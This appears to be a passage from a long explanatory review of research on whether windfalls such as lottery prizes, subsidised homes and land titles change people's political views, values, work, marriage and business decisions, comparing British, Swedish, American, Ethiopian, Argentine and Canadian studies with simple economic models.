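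However, support for a party is poor evidence about ethics because people choose parties for many reasons. Powdthavee and Oswald's closest measure of a moral view was a question about whether ordinary people get a fair share of the nation's wealth, with agreement rated from 1 to 5. A win ten times larger was associated with a score about 0.04 points higher. This is weak evidence that winning changed anyone's mind. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it partly reflects differences between people who won large and small amounts, since the researchers did not restrict this analysis to changes within the same person. The link appeared only among Conservative supporters and was close to zero among everyone else, which makes it hard to argue that winning led egalitarians to abandon their principles.

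Powdthavee and Oswald's own theoretical model doesn't require ethics to be flexible either. In the model, a voter chooses how left-wing a government she wants so as to maximise

g × v(P) + (1 − g) × u(y(1 − t))

In this model, a voter weighs the benefit she gets from public services against the benefit she gets from her own spending. A more left-wing government provides more services and charges more tax. If her income doubles, each percentage point of tax costs her twice as many pounds, but each pound also matters less to her. She moves right only if the value of a pound to her falls by less than half. If the benefit of spending rises with the logarithm of income, the two effects cancel and she doesn't move.

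This calculation holds g constant, so a voter moves right in the model only because her circumstances have changed. She still cares about public services, relative to her own spending, exactly as much as she did before.

People's beliefs could also have changed. A reply on the political science site Good Authority pointed out that the results are consistent with people voting for what they think is the public good, if their finances affect their view of what that is. Someone who never flies is unlikely to see airport delays as an important public problem, but may start to after buying a few plane tickets. According to the reply, Oswald disagreed.

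*A lottery win could change the way you vote* (Henriques, 2018) reports another explanation from Powdthavee, that winners come to feel entitled to the money, much as people feel entitled to their wages, and resent losing it to taxes. That change would be self-serving. But the researchers did not ask winners whether they felt entitled, and the Swedish winners, if anything, came to credit luck more for success.

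### American winners of much larger prizes

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution*, surveyed 342 American winners and ran a parallel survey of the public. The winners' prizes ranged from $48,000 to $15.1 million, paid in yearly instalments over twenty years. Some winners had shared tickets with a group. Of the prizes won by people who played alone, 83 percent exceeded $1 million, so these winners had far more new wealth to protect than the British ones.

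Winners of larger prizes were more likely to want to abolish the estate tax, the federal tax on what people leave when they die. The averages for different prize sizes suggest that each extra $100,000 raised support for abolition by roughly 0.3 percentage points among people who had played alone. Among people who had shared a ticket, most of whom won much less, the increase was about 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The difference suggests that each extra dollar has less effect as prizes grow, but the estimate for shared tickets is too imprecise to be sure.

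Broader attitudes changed little. Doherty and colleagues found no significant effect on five other questions about economic policy. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*, quotes their findings on four general questions about social inequality. On three of them, the estimated effect of a bigger prize was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The only one close to significance was about whether people in high positions have special abilities.

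The sample included only 342 winners, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in these attitudes. They also did not know how many tickets people had bought, and winners who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Still, if wealth made people generally less egalitarian, the effect should have been clearer among winners of more than $1 million than among winners of a few thousand pounds. Instead, the clearest change was in opinions about the estate tax, which many of these winners' heirs might now have to pay.

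For *The Rich Are Different*, Peterson (2016) used voter files, which record Americans' party registration, instead of interviewing winners. According to HuffPost, he looked up about 1,900 winners in these files. Their prizes ranged from $10,000 to $1.7 million. Winners of larger amounts were somewhat more likely to be registered Republicans, by about 3.5 percentage points for a prize ten times larger, although this estimate falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

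The shift came from people who had not already registered with a party. HuffPost calls the effect on people who had registered before winning modest, and Brännlund and colleagues report that Peterson found an effect only among those not previously registered with a party. So there is little sign that money turned committed Democrats into Republicans. Some of the new Republicans may have leaned that way for years and registered only after the win, while others may have had no firm view until the money gave them a reason to choose. Voter files cannot show which happened, but neither would require someone to give up a settled conviction.

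### Why the British estimate is so much larger

The British shift of 0.124 points equals 0.085 standard deviations (SD). If a win of about £2,700 has that effect, simple scaling gives about 3.2 SD per £100,000. After adjustment for inflation and the exchange rate, this is about 1.5 SD per $100,000, nearly 70 times the Swedish estimate of 0.022 SD for left-right placement. Taken literally, the British estimate implies that $100,000 would turn a mild Labour supporter into a mild Conservative. The American effects are about as large as the Swedish ones, as far as Brännlund and colleagues could compare them.

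Powdthavee and Oswald could fairly object to this scaling, because they assumed the effect rises with the logarithm of the win. On that assumption, winning £100,000 instead of £100 shifts a person by about 0.10 SD, only about twice what the Swedish estimate implies for the same sum. But the assumption also means that winning £100 instead of £10 matters as much as winning £100,000 instead of £10,000, although £90 makes almost no difference to a household's total wealth. When the researchers used the win in pounds instead of its logarithm, the effect on party choice was no longer distinguishable from zero.

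Self-interest can hardly explain the effect of such small sums. Britain doesn't tax the prize itself, as Mother Jones noted in a sceptical post about the study. A prize of £2,700 saved at 5 percent interest would earn £135 a year, and a winner taxed at 20 percent would owe £27 of that. In the British data, people with twice the household income were only about 1.5 percentage points more likely to prefer the Conservatives to Labour, after the researchers allowed for job, education and other characteristics. A single modest win is unlikely to matter more than having twice the income every year.

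One likely source of error is that the bigger winners were heavier gamblers, who may also differ politically. Such differences can look like effects of winning. In the Norwegian records that Geys and Sørensen used, for example, 82 percent of recent winners voted, compared with 72 percent of everyone else. When they compared recent winners with people who had won in earlier years, and so were known to play, turnout was 82 percent in both groups. The ten-point gap therefore came from the kind of people who play, including their age, rather than from the money.

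Powdthavee and Oswald dealt well with the simplest form of this problem by comparing people with themselves over time, which neither American study could do. This removes every lasting difference between heavy and light gamblers. Powdthavee and Oswald also found that supporting the Conservatives in one year did not predict a bigger win the next, and that the shift appeared in both halves of the period and in both the north and south of Britain. They argued that any bias would have to come from a sudden political change in the same year as the win, and that this change would have to be greater for people who won more.

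Winnings and political views could change together, without either affecting the other, if people's gambling changes along with the rest of their lives. Powdthavee and Oswald found that people's wins were about two thirds smaller after they completed a university degree. A degree cannot affect luck, so these people had probably started to gamble less. The researchers adjusted for education, but they could not adjust for changes that the interviewers didn't ask about, such as new friends or a new taste for risk. For example, a man might join a group of colleagues who bet every weekend and vote Conservative, and both his winnings and his politics might change as a result.

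The interviewers also asked how much people had won in total, but not how much they had spent to win it. A man who bet £800 over a year and collected £600 would count as a big winner, even though he had lost £200.

To check for such problems, Powdthavee and Oswald tested whether winning exactly £1 affected people's politics, which it should not. They found almost no effect, but the confidence interval ran from about 10 percentage points towards Labour to 11 towards the Conservatives, so the test could not have detected a bias as large as the effect they reported.

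The small number of large wins makes these problems worse. The British winnings totaled about £2 million, compared with $277 million in the Swedish survey and $613 million in the study by Doherty and colleagues. The British standard error is about 0.53 SD per $100,000, so an estimate would have to exceed roughly 1.05 SD to be significant. That threshold is nearly 50 times the Swedish effect of 0.022 SD, so if the true effect in Britain is the same size, any significant estimate would greatly overstate it. Chance alone would rarely produce a result as strong as the British one (the p-value is about 0.005), so changes in gambling probably contributed as well.

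Winning may also have a psychological effect unrelated to the size of the prize. A man who wins £2,000 may feel lucky or newly prosperous for a few months and come to favour the party he associates with success. Because that change would come from winning rather than from wealth, it would be weak evidence of what a person would want with £10 million.

### How much of the British claim survives

Lottery winners probably move slightly towards right-wing parties. Powdthavee and Oswald found this in Britain, Peterson found it in the United States, and Swedish winners also became a little more likely to support right-wing parties. But the Swedish and American estimates are much better guides to the size of the shift, because they are based on prizes large enough to change what people can afford.

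The claim that morality follows self-interest has much less support. Only the British researchers make it, and their evidence is mostly about party support. Robert Ford, a political scientist who praised the study's design in The Conversation, said it would go too far to conclude that people always vote for their own interests. When researchers asked winners of large prizes about specific policies, the clearest changes were in their views on wealth and inheritance taxes. Winners could oppose these taxes out of self-interest without any change in their values.

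## Homes won by lottery in Addis Ababa

Most of the Swedish and British winners gained little compared with what they could expect to earn over their lives. In Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, the government uses lotteries to sell subsidised apartments, mostly to people who live in slums, and a typical win is worth several years of household spending. Researchers found no sign that these larger gains changed how people feel about inequality in general or made them more selfish. But winners gave luck less weight than losers did in explaining economic success.

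### How much winners gained

More than 700,000 people registered for the apartments, in a city of just over a million households. Applicants had to own no property, have lived in the city for at least six months and save every month towards a deposit. *The Demand for and Impacts of Government Housing* (Franklin, 2025) studies the draw of March 2015, in which 130,000 early applicants competed for about 34,000 apartments. A computer picked the winners at random, but the government reserved 30 percent of the apartments for women and 20 percent for public employees. To allow for this, Franklin sampled winners and losers equally from each category of applicant. The survey team interviewed 783 winning and 781 losing households soon after the draw, and returned about three and eight years later.

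Winners still had to buy their apartments, at an average price of about $10,400. They paid a fifth of it up front and the rest through a 15-year mortgage at 9.5 percent interest. Land and construction had cost about $22,400 per apartment, and Franklin estimates that by 2024 the average apartment would have sold for about $27,000, adjusted for inflation. Households that lost the lottery spent about $2,800 a year on average, including the market value of their housing. The gain was worth about four years of that spending if we value the apartment at cost, and six years at its 2024 price. The 928 households that won apartments near the city centre paid the same subsidised price for homes worth about $54,000, so their gain was worth more than fifteen years of spending.

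Converting the gain into a yearly income, as researchers did for the Swedish prizes, allows a rough comparison. Over 20 years at 2 percent interest, a gain of $12,000 to $16,700 comes to $720 to $1,000 a year, or 26 to 36 percent of an average household's spending. A Swedish household expecting $1.37 million over its remaining years would have to win roughly $350,000 to $490,000 to gain as much in proportion. Fewer than one in five respondents to the Swedish survey had won even $100,000.

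However, winners could not easily spend this wealth. The law barred them from selling for the first five years. They could rent the apartment out, but the average rent in 2017 was about $92 a month, slightly less than a typical mortgage payment. Franklin found no effect on household income, and three years after the draw winners spent $3.90 a month more than losers on things other than housing and transport (standard error $4.80).

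Franklin describes the applicants as overwhelmingly poor, while the University of Oslo's *Betydningen av bosted og boligformue* (2023), a press release about a doctoral thesis on the lottery, describes them as middle class by Ethiopian standards. Both descriptions are reasonable. Only 2.6 percent of applicants lived in homes as well built as the new apartments, but applicants could save for a deposit and spent only a little less than other households in the city. People who struggle to afford food might respond differently to a windfall.

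### Who moved in

Three years after the draw, 46 percent of the winning households lived in their apartments and 39 percent rented them out. By 2024, 51 percent lived in them, 32 percent rented them out and 15 percent had sold them.

Moving in usually meant leaving a cramped home near the centre for a solid one on the outskirts. Franklin considered whether so many people did this because the extra wealth led them to buy more housing, or because they had wanted this kind of home all along and been unable to find one.

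The evidence favours the second explanation. Winning raised the quality of a household's housing by 0.68 SD on average. It also put the household 4.4 kilometres further from the centre, where losers lived an average of 5.4 kilometres away. Yet the market value of winners' housing rose by only $2.50 a month (standard error $1.80), from a base of $78. Winners who moved had swapped a good location for a good building of about the same value, and they did so more because they had the option than because they were rich.

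Among households that had rented privately before the draw, those that had spent more on building quality were more likely to move into the homes they won, and those that had spent more on location were less likely to. Income and wealth made no difference. Franklin could observe people's preferences before the windfall, which the researchers in Sweden could not, and those preferences seem to have guided what people did afterwards. But they are only preferences about housing, and a person's taste in homes could stay the same while their concern for other people changed.

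### Wellbeing and generosity

Other researchers used the housing lottery to study wellbeing and political attitudes. Andersen (2018), in *Pre analysis plan for analyses of effects of the Integrated Housing*, set out the design before the interviews began. The team planned to interview 3,000 people, half of them winners, from late 2018 to early 2019. With 1,500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between them is about

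√(1/1,500 + 1/1,500) = 0.037 SD

An estimate of exactly zero would then rule out effects larger than about 0.07 SD in either direction. Because the team was testing several outcomes, it needed stronger evidence for each one, and calculated that it could reliably detect effects of 0.13 SD or more.

Andersen, Kotsadam and Somville (2022), in *Material resources and well-being*, found that winners were more satisfied with their lives and less distressed about money than losers, but that winning had no effect on psychological distress on average. The gain in satisfaction matters for the studies of values because unchanged attitudes would be weak evidence of stability if people hardly cared about the apartments.

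Earlier studies in developing countries had found that much smaller gifts improved mental health. The University of Oslo press release suggests that the difference arose because those studies mostly covered extremely poor people, for whom extra money may do more good. Another possible reason is that some winners lost touch with their neighbours. J-PAL's *Housing Lottery to Increase Demand for Formal Government Housing and Improve Welfare*, a summary of Franklin's early results by a research network that studies poverty, reports that winners had about two fewer social interactions a week than losers, who had 11.4. A winner could worry less about money but feel lonelier. Franklin found that winners' social lives had largely recovered after eight years.

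*Wealth and charitable giving* (Kotsadam and Somville, 2024) tested whether wealth makes people more selfish by offering lottery winners and losers the chance to donate to charities. Winners were no more likely than losers to donate. They gave slightly more money, but not a larger share of their income.

What this implies about values depends on how we measure a winner's means. Suppose a person divides her resources M between her own consumption c and a gift g so as to maximise

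(1 − a) ln(c) + a ln(g)

Here a is how much she cares about the charity compared with her own consumption. Her best gift is g = aM, so if a stays the same, she gives the same fraction of her resources however rich she becomes. If M is her income, winners and losers gave similar fractions, which fits an unchanged a. If M also includes the apartment, her resources have grown by perhaps a third, and a gift only slightly larger than before would mean a had fallen.

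Income is probably the better measure, since winners could not spend the apartment. They also barely raised their own spending on anything besides housing and transport. If they had become more selfish, we would expect them to spend more on themselves while giving the same amount to others. Kotsadam and Somville conclude that people do not become more selfish when they get wealthier. The evidence supports this for a gain that people mostly cannot spend, but winners of a large cash prize would provide a harder test.

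J-PAL reports that winners also gave more time and money to community projects, by 0.112 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence of generosity, because owners benefit when their neighbours help look after shared buildings and follow common rules.

### Taxes on homeowners and beliefs about luck

Andersen, Franklin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?*, found that winning a home had no effect on general support for redistribution or on dislike of unequal outcomes (inequality aversion). As in Sweden, though, winners became less supportive of taxes they would have to pay, in this case taxes on homeowners.

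The Ethiopian result adds to the Swedish one because the typical gain was much larger. For each $100,000 won, the Swedish data ruled out changes in support for redistribution of more than about 0.03 SD. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, those data leave open a change of up to about 0.13 SD from a $400,000 win. The Ethiopian team planned its survey to detect effects of about that size from a comparable gain.

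Andersen and colleagues did find that winners were less likely than losers to emphasise luck when explaining economic success. They interpret this as a self-serving bias, a tendency to believe what is convenient or flattering. In a 2020 working paper with the same title, they also reported that winners were more likely to blame poverty on people's character. They left this finding out of the published abstract, so it may be less secure.

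Ordinary learning can hardly explain the change, because a person who learned from gaining several years' worth of spending in a random draw would give luck more weight. According to the University of Oslo press release, the result suggests that people can quickly come to feel entitled to new wealth.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. First, the researchers compared winners with losers, so the losers' beliefs may have changed instead. Someone who has saved for years and watched other people win homes may come to think that success is mostly luck, and a winner who never changed her mind would then seem to play down luck by comparison. Second, winners did work for their homes to some extent. They had to find the deposit and keep up the mortgage, and Franklin found that most had paid it off within eight years. Winners may therefore believe, with some justification,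 that they earned their apartments.

The mortgage may also help explain why Swedish winners, who owed nothing in return for their money, if anything came to credit luck more than hard work. The smaller size of the Swedish prizes is a less likely explanation, because even when multiplied by four, the upper limit of the Swedish confidence interval allows a self-serving shift of only about 0.03 SD towards crediting hard work.

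### Land titles in Buenos Aires

In *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky studied people who became owners of the land they already lived on. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984, the provincial congress passed a law to buy the land and give it to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation. The other five went to court, and one of them later settled.

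Squatters on some tracts therefore received legal titles while their neighbours on other tracts did not. The families could not have known in 1981 which owners would sue, and those offered titles resembled the rest in age, education and nationality. The owners' decisions thus worked much like a lottery, although nobody drew the winners at random.

In *Property Rights and Beliefs*, an earlier draft, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004) compared the answers of 313 households that had arrived before the owners decided. They also hired a polling firm to ask the general population of Buenos Aires the same questions. The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed.

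| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed without the support of a large group | 32 | 44 | 44 |
| Money is important for happiness | 49 | 67 | 67 |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| Other people can be trusted | 30 | 41 | 48 |

Some families missed the chance of a title because they had moved away or had not completed the paperwork, and such families might have held unusual beliefs anyway. The researchers dealt with this by starting from who was offered a title instead of who received one:

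effect of a title = (difference in answers between families offered and not offered a title) ÷ (share of offered families who received one)

In the main settlement, the occupants of 592 of the 672 parcels on offer, or 88 percent, received titles. A 10-point difference in answers between families who were offered titles and those who were not would therefore mean that receiving a title changed answers by about 11 points. This calculation assumes that an offer affected beliefs only if the family received the title.

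The effects are large for three of the four questions. The difference on money and happiness is 18 percentage points, more than a third of a standard deviation, whereas Swedish winners' answers to a similar question barely changed. The difference on hard work, the belief most useful for justifying good fortune, is only about 5 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −5 to 14. The squatters' answers therefore do not clearly support the Ethiopian finding on luck, though the sample is too small to contradict it.

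Di Tella and colleagues describe two ways property could change beliefs. People may learn from experience, or they may adopt beliefs that suit their position. The researchers saw suggestive evidence for the second, partly because the effects remained after they adjusted for income, education and house size. But people could also learn from having a secure title, which those adjustments don't account for. The squatters had resisted eviction together, so a squatter who still risked eviction had good reason to think she needed a large group behind her. Once she owned her land, she needed the group less. The titled squatters also ended up with beliefs much like those of other people in Buenos Aires, as we would expect if their lives had become more ordinary.

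### Self-serving beliefs and values

The Ethiopian winners' view of luck is a belief about how the economy works, but it can still affect what they support. Suppose a woman wants the government to help people who are poor through bad luck, but not people who could have avoided poverty. Her support for aid might then be

support = w × p

where w is how much she cares about helping unlucky people and p is the share of poor people she thinks were unlucky. If w is 10 and she thinks 70 percent were unlucky, her support is 7. If she wins an apartment and comes to think that only 50 percent were unlucky, it falls to 5. She would vote differently, but w is the same, and so is her ranking of outcomes in which she knows who was unlucky.

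One objection is that she changed her estimate because the new one was more comfortable, not because she had learned anything about poor people. Someone who cared only about helping the unlucky would want to know who they were, so her new belief suggests that she also cares about something else, such as feeling that she deserves her home. But she may have cared about that just as much before she won, when she had no apartment to justify. In that case, the windfall changed which belief was comfortable without changing her values.

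Her response to evidence would help settle the matter. If she learns that 70 percent of poor people really were unlucky and her support returns to 7, she had only been mistaken. If she accepts the figure but still wants less aid than before, w has probably fallen. People who reject every inconvenient figure are harder to classify, since they might act the same way whether or not they still cared.

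Even if winners' values stay stable, a self-serving change in their beliefs could matter a great deal. If people who gain wealth by luck come to believe that wealth is mostly earned, they may sincerely oppose helping people who were less lucky, and inequality could then sustain itself. General support for redistribution did not detectably fall among the Ethiopian winners, but the change in belief may have been too small to produce a detectable drop. For example, if winning reduces belief in luck by 0.15 SD, and people whose belief in luck is 1 SD lower support redistribution by 0.2 SD less, support would fall by only 0.03 SD, far less than the researchers could expect to detect.

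The woman in the example might not notice the change. She would still say that unlucky people deserve help, and she would mean it, so a survey about her principles alone would miss the change too.

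## Work, marriage and business after a win

Tax records show what winners do, which can include changes that they don't notice in themselves and that opinion surveys can miss. In the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, winners earn less than they would have without the prize, though most keep working. Some marry sooner, have a first child earlier or start a small business. Few of these changes require new values, since many winners may have wanted to make them before they won.

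### How much less American winners work

Golosov and colleagues found that each extra $100 of after-tax wealth lowered a household's yearly earnings by about $2.30 over the next five years, or about $2,300 a year for a gain of $100,000. That gain gives a 44-year-old about $4,100 a year for life, so he uses roughly half of it to work less.

The researchers repeated this calculation using each winner's actual age. They estimated that a dollar of unearned income, meaning income that doesn't come from work, lowers household earnings by 52 cents. It also lowers the tax on those earnings by 11 cents, so spending rises by

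1 − 0.523 + 0.106 = 0.583

or about 58 cents. The version that Golosov and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024 also puts the fall in earnings at about 50 cents. These estimates assume that winners spread their prizes evenly, but the researchers got nearly the same results when they instead estimated winners' savings from income such as interest and dividends.

Poorer and richer winners responded differently:

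| Effect | Lowest-income quarter | All winners | Highest-income quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly household earnings per $100 of wealth | $1.33 | $2.34 | $3.13 |
| Fall in the share of winners with a job, per $100,000 | 5.2 points | 3.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Fall in household earnings per dollar of unearned income | 31 cents | 52 cents | 67 cents |
| Rise in spending per dollar of unearned income | 73 cents | 58 cents | 50 cents |

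More of the poorer winners stop working, and they can more easily afford to, even if they care about their jobs as much as richer winners do. An extra $4,100 a year replaces about half the pay from an $8,000 part-time job, but only about a twentieth of an $80,000 salary.

About half of the fall in winners' own wages came from people who stopped working, and the rest from people who stayed employed but earned less. Some of those who stopped were close to retirement. Among winners aged 62 to 64, an extra $100,000 in winnings raised the chance of leaving work for at least two years from 40 percent to about 45 percent.

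Some winners who stayed employed seem to have used the money to choose a different sort of job. An extra $10,000 a year didn't change how often they switched employers, but it raised the chance of moving to an employer with lower average pay by 2.2 percentage points and lowered the chance of moving to a better-paying one by 2.1 points. They may have accepted less pay for more pleasant work or more convenient hours, though tax records aren't enough to confirm this.

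Winners cut their earnings by less per dollar won as prizes grow. Winners of $30,000 to $300,000 reduce household earnings by more than $5.50 a year for each $100 of wealth, while winners of over $1 million reduce them by less than $1. Once a winner has stopped working, a bigger prize can't lower her earnings further.

### Why other studies give lower figures

Researchers often cite a much smaller figure for Sweden, about 11 cents per dollar, from a 2015 working paper by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues. The published version, *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), replaced this average with a range, from 17 cents for someone who wins at 20 to 4 cents for someone who wins at 60.

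These figures add up the after-tax income that a winner gives up over the rest of her working life. The average Swedish winner is about 49 and loses 0.576 kronor of after-tax income a year for every 100 kronor won. Over the 16.4 years until she reaches 65, the usual retirement age, the loss comes to

0.576 × 16.4 = 9.4 kronor

or about 9 cents per dollar. A 20-year-old has many more years in which to cut back, and a 60-year-old has only a few.

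Golosov and colleagues recalculated both countries' figures in the same ways to make the comparison fair. The table gives the fall in earnings per dollar of unearned income. The Swedish figures are for someone who wins at 30.

| What the figure measures | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's own earnings before tax | 43 cents | 27 cents |
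| Winner's own earnings before tax, with a lower interest rate | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner's own earnings after tax, with a lower interest rate | 41 cents | 14 cents |

The headline American figure is 52 cents and the Swedish figure is 14, a gap of 38 cents. The gap halves when both figures measure household earnings before tax. Tax affects the Swedish figure more. For every 100 kronor won, a Swedish winner gives up work that costs her employer 1.41 kronor a year, but her after-tax income falls by only 0.58 kronor.

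Even on the same measure, Swedes cut back on work about 40 percent less than Americans. Sweden's high taxes can't easily explain this, since they reduce the pay people lose by taking time off and so should encourage them to work less. Retirement rules may explain part of it. The Swedish pension system steers most people towards retiring at 65, and Cesarini and colleagues found no clear effect of winning on retirement.

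Dutch winners appear to cut back on work about as much as Swedish winners. IZA's *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, a summary of the Dutch research, reports that a prize of €100,000 lowered earnings by €1,160 in the first year and by €1,770 in the third. In the paper itself, van Ours, Suetens and Picchio found that winners worked fewer hours but rarely stopped working, and that most of the effect came from young single people without children. However, the Dutch estimate for household earnings is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the American one.

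The study of Massachusetts winners by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, also gives a figure of about 11 cents. They surveyed 237 people who had won large prizes in the mid-1980s, payable over twenty years, and 259 who had won between $100 and $5,000. Golosov and colleagues came close to the same figure with their own data by copying three of the earlier choices:

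- Counting prizes before tax, which overstates how much richer winners became, lowered the estimate from 52 cents to 33.
- Counting only the winner's own wages lowered it to 24 cents.
- Using an interest rate of 10 percent instead of 2.5 percent lowered it to 13 cents.

At 10 percent interest, $100,000 seems to give a 44-year-old $9,400 a year instead of $4,100, so the same cut in earnings looks like a much smaller share of the gain. Golosov and colleagues applied their method to the Massachusetts data and got nearly the same answer as Imbens and colleagues. The low figure therefore comes mainly from how the earlier researchers measured prizes and earnings, rather than from which people they compared.

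### Why someone with the same values works less

Economists expect people to work less when they get richer, even if their preferences never change. Suppose a woman divides her week between a job and free time so as to maximise

b × ln(free time) + (1 − b) × ln(spending)

Here b is how much she cares about free time compared with the things money buys. Her best choice is to take free time worth

b × (wage × hours available + unearned income)

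If she earns $20 an hour, has 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time, and has a b of 0.5, she takes free time worth 0.5 × $1,600, or $800. That is 40 hours, so she works the other 40 and spends the $800 she earns. If a prize then brings her $200 a week, she takes free time worth 0.5 × ($1,600 + $200), or $900. She now has 45 free hours, works 35, earns $700 and spends $900. Her b is still 0.5, but she has used half of the prize for time off and half for spending, much as American winners do.

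A lottery winner may work less because an hour off costs her the same wages as before, but the things those wages would buy matter less to her now that she is richer.

Imbens and colleagues used a fuller version of this model, in which people plan over many years and need a minimum amount of free time and of each good. Each extra dollar still lowers earnings by roughly b, but the minimum amounts also affect how much people work, so we can no longer infer a winner's b from her hours before the prize. If she works much less after winning, she may always have cared a lot about free time, or she may have come to care about it more since the win.

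The timing of the cutbacks gives a little evidence about whether winners' tastes changed. If their taste for leisure kept growing, they should work less each year. Among Swedes who won before age 55, earnings fell at once and for a decade stayed about the same amount below what they would have been without the win. In the United States, the effect grew slightly over five years.

Swedish winners reduced their earnings by similar amounts whether they got a lump sum or monthly instalments of the same value. We would expect this from people who plan ahead and have stable preferences. If suddenly receiving a large sum changed what people wanted, lump-sum winners should have reduced their earnings more. These results don't rule out an immediate and lasting change in values, which would also lower earnings at once and keep them low.

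### How much winners care about work

Many people work for companionship, status or a sense of achievement as well as pay. A prize makes the pay less important but doesn't change the other reasons. If those reasons matter, winners who care most about work should be the most likely to keep working.

In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao studied 117 people from Ohio and Iowa who had been working when they won prizes averaging $3.63 million. Seventeen, or 14.5 percent, had stopped working. About 63 percent had stayed full-time with the same organisation, 11 percent had gone part-time there and 10 percent had started a business.

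The researchers measured work centrality, meaning how important work is in a person's life in general. Winners rated its importance from 1 to 7 and said how far they agreed with six statements, such as that work should be central to life. Winners with higher scores were less likely to have quit, after adjusting for age, education, occupation, job satisfaction and other characteristics.

Work centrality mattered most among the biggest winners. The researchers estimate that a work centrality score one point higher lowers the odds of quitting by about 27 percent for someone who wins $1 million and about 57 percent for someone who wins $10 million. Someone who wins $50,000 usually has to keep working even if he cares little about it, while a $10 million winner can choose, so his decision depends much more on what he wants. One 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million wrote that the money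 had not affected his work habits or his goals.

Arvey and colleagues measured work centrality only after the win, up to 12 years later, so winners who quit may have decided afterwards that work had never mattered much. The researchers pointed out that if money changed how people felt about work, bigger winners should have had different scores from smaller ones, and they found no significant link between the size of the win and work centrality. But with 117 people, they could have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.18.

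Answers from people who have not won avoid this problem. For Work / Against Work, a website that collects research on work, describes surveys in which about 90 percent of Israeli workers said they would keep working if they no longer needed the money. Those who expected to stop tended to have low work centrality, like the American winners who did stop. The website also reports the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan's finding that 11 percent of 576 American winners had quit. Workers' expectations therefore look fairly similar to winners' behavior, although the two groups lived in different countries.

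These low rates of quitting probably don't apply to most winners of very large prizes. Only 16 percent of the winners Arvey and colleagues reached returned the questionnaire, and people who still worked may have been more willing to answer questions about work. Arvey and colleagues also cite earlier research by Kaplan, which found that nearly 80 percent of people who won $1 million had quit.

Earnings records from Massachusetts suggest that many people work mainly because they need the money, but that many others want to work for reasons other than pay. Imbens and colleagues identified 43 winners whose prizes paid more than $100,000 a year. The share of them with any earnings fell from 70 percent in the year before the win to 33 percent six years after it. Some would have retired anyway, since the share also fell among winners of small prizes, from 69 to 57 percent. Still, a third of the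 big winners were earning money from work when their prizes paid an average of $160,000 a year, about nine times what the group had earned before.

### Couples, marriage and children

Married lottery winners reduce their earnings more than their spouses do. J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply*, a summary of the Swedish research, reports that for every 100 kronor won, yearly earnings fell by 0.98 kronor among married winners and 0.46 kronor among their spouses. In the United States, married winners reduced their wages by 64 cents per dollar of unearned income, and their spouses reduced theirs by about a third as much.

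Cesarini and colleagues conclude that couples don't make decisions as a single unit, because it matters which partner wins. It wouldn't matter if couples shared all their money and agreed on what they wanted. Perhaps the winner has a stronger claim on the money, or more say in how to use it. A windfall could then change how a couple lives by giving one person's wishes more weight, without changing what either person values. However, winners and their spouses already differed before the win, so some of the gap between their responses may come from which partner plays the lottery.

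Money also affects whether people marry. In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025) studied more than 888,000 Americans who had won at least $1,000 between the ages of 25 and 44. Among single winners, each $100,000 won raised the share who were married a year later by 2.7 percentage points. The effect was similar for men and women and reached 8.8 points for prizes above $250,000.

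About half of this increase remained after five years. The rest faded because some marriages ended and some couples had only married earlier than they otherwise would have. Those couples seem to have already wanted to marry, and the prize removed a financial obstacle. Other marriages may have happened because money made the winner more attractive to possible partners. In those cases the windfall gave the winner new options, and the partner's wishes mattered as much as the winner's.

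The results for births are clearer. Bulman and colleagues found a small rise in births in the year after a win, mostly among people without children, but no increase in the total number over five years. They could rule out an increase of more than about one child for every hundred people who won $100,000. Only prizes above $1 million showed any sign of raising the total, and that result was barely significant. Money seems to have affected when people became parents much more than how many children they wanted, although some of the younger winners may have had more children after the five years.

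Winners who had children sooner were much less likely than other new parents to work or study afterwards. They seem to have used the money to stay at home with a young child, which suggests they had been waiting until they could pay for time at home as well as for the child's expenses.

Researchers disagree about how lottery wins affect divorce. Golosov and colleagues found that $100,000 in winnings lowered the chance of divorce by about 0.7 percentage points. Bulman and colleagues found no decrease and, if anything, a rise, which came from states where winners can keep more of the prize after a divorce. Their winners were younger on average and many had won small prizes, which may explain some of the difference between the findings. The difference between states suggests that some winners already wanted to leave their marriages and did so when they could afford it.

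### Starting and closing businesses

D'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues (2025), in *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs*, linked lottery prizes of $1,000 or more in one Canadian province to tax records. Winners aged 21 to 54 became more likely to own a business, and some left paid jobs to run one. Winners aged 55 to 64 became less likely to own an incorporated company, the type more likely to grow. Many who gave up their companies had not returned to business five years later, and older winners also left paid jobs, so they had in effect retired.

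A simple explanation for both results is that younger winners could now afford to work for themselves and older ones could afford to stop working. Many in both groups had probably wanted to do so before they won. A change in ambition, whether up or down, would not easily explain both results.

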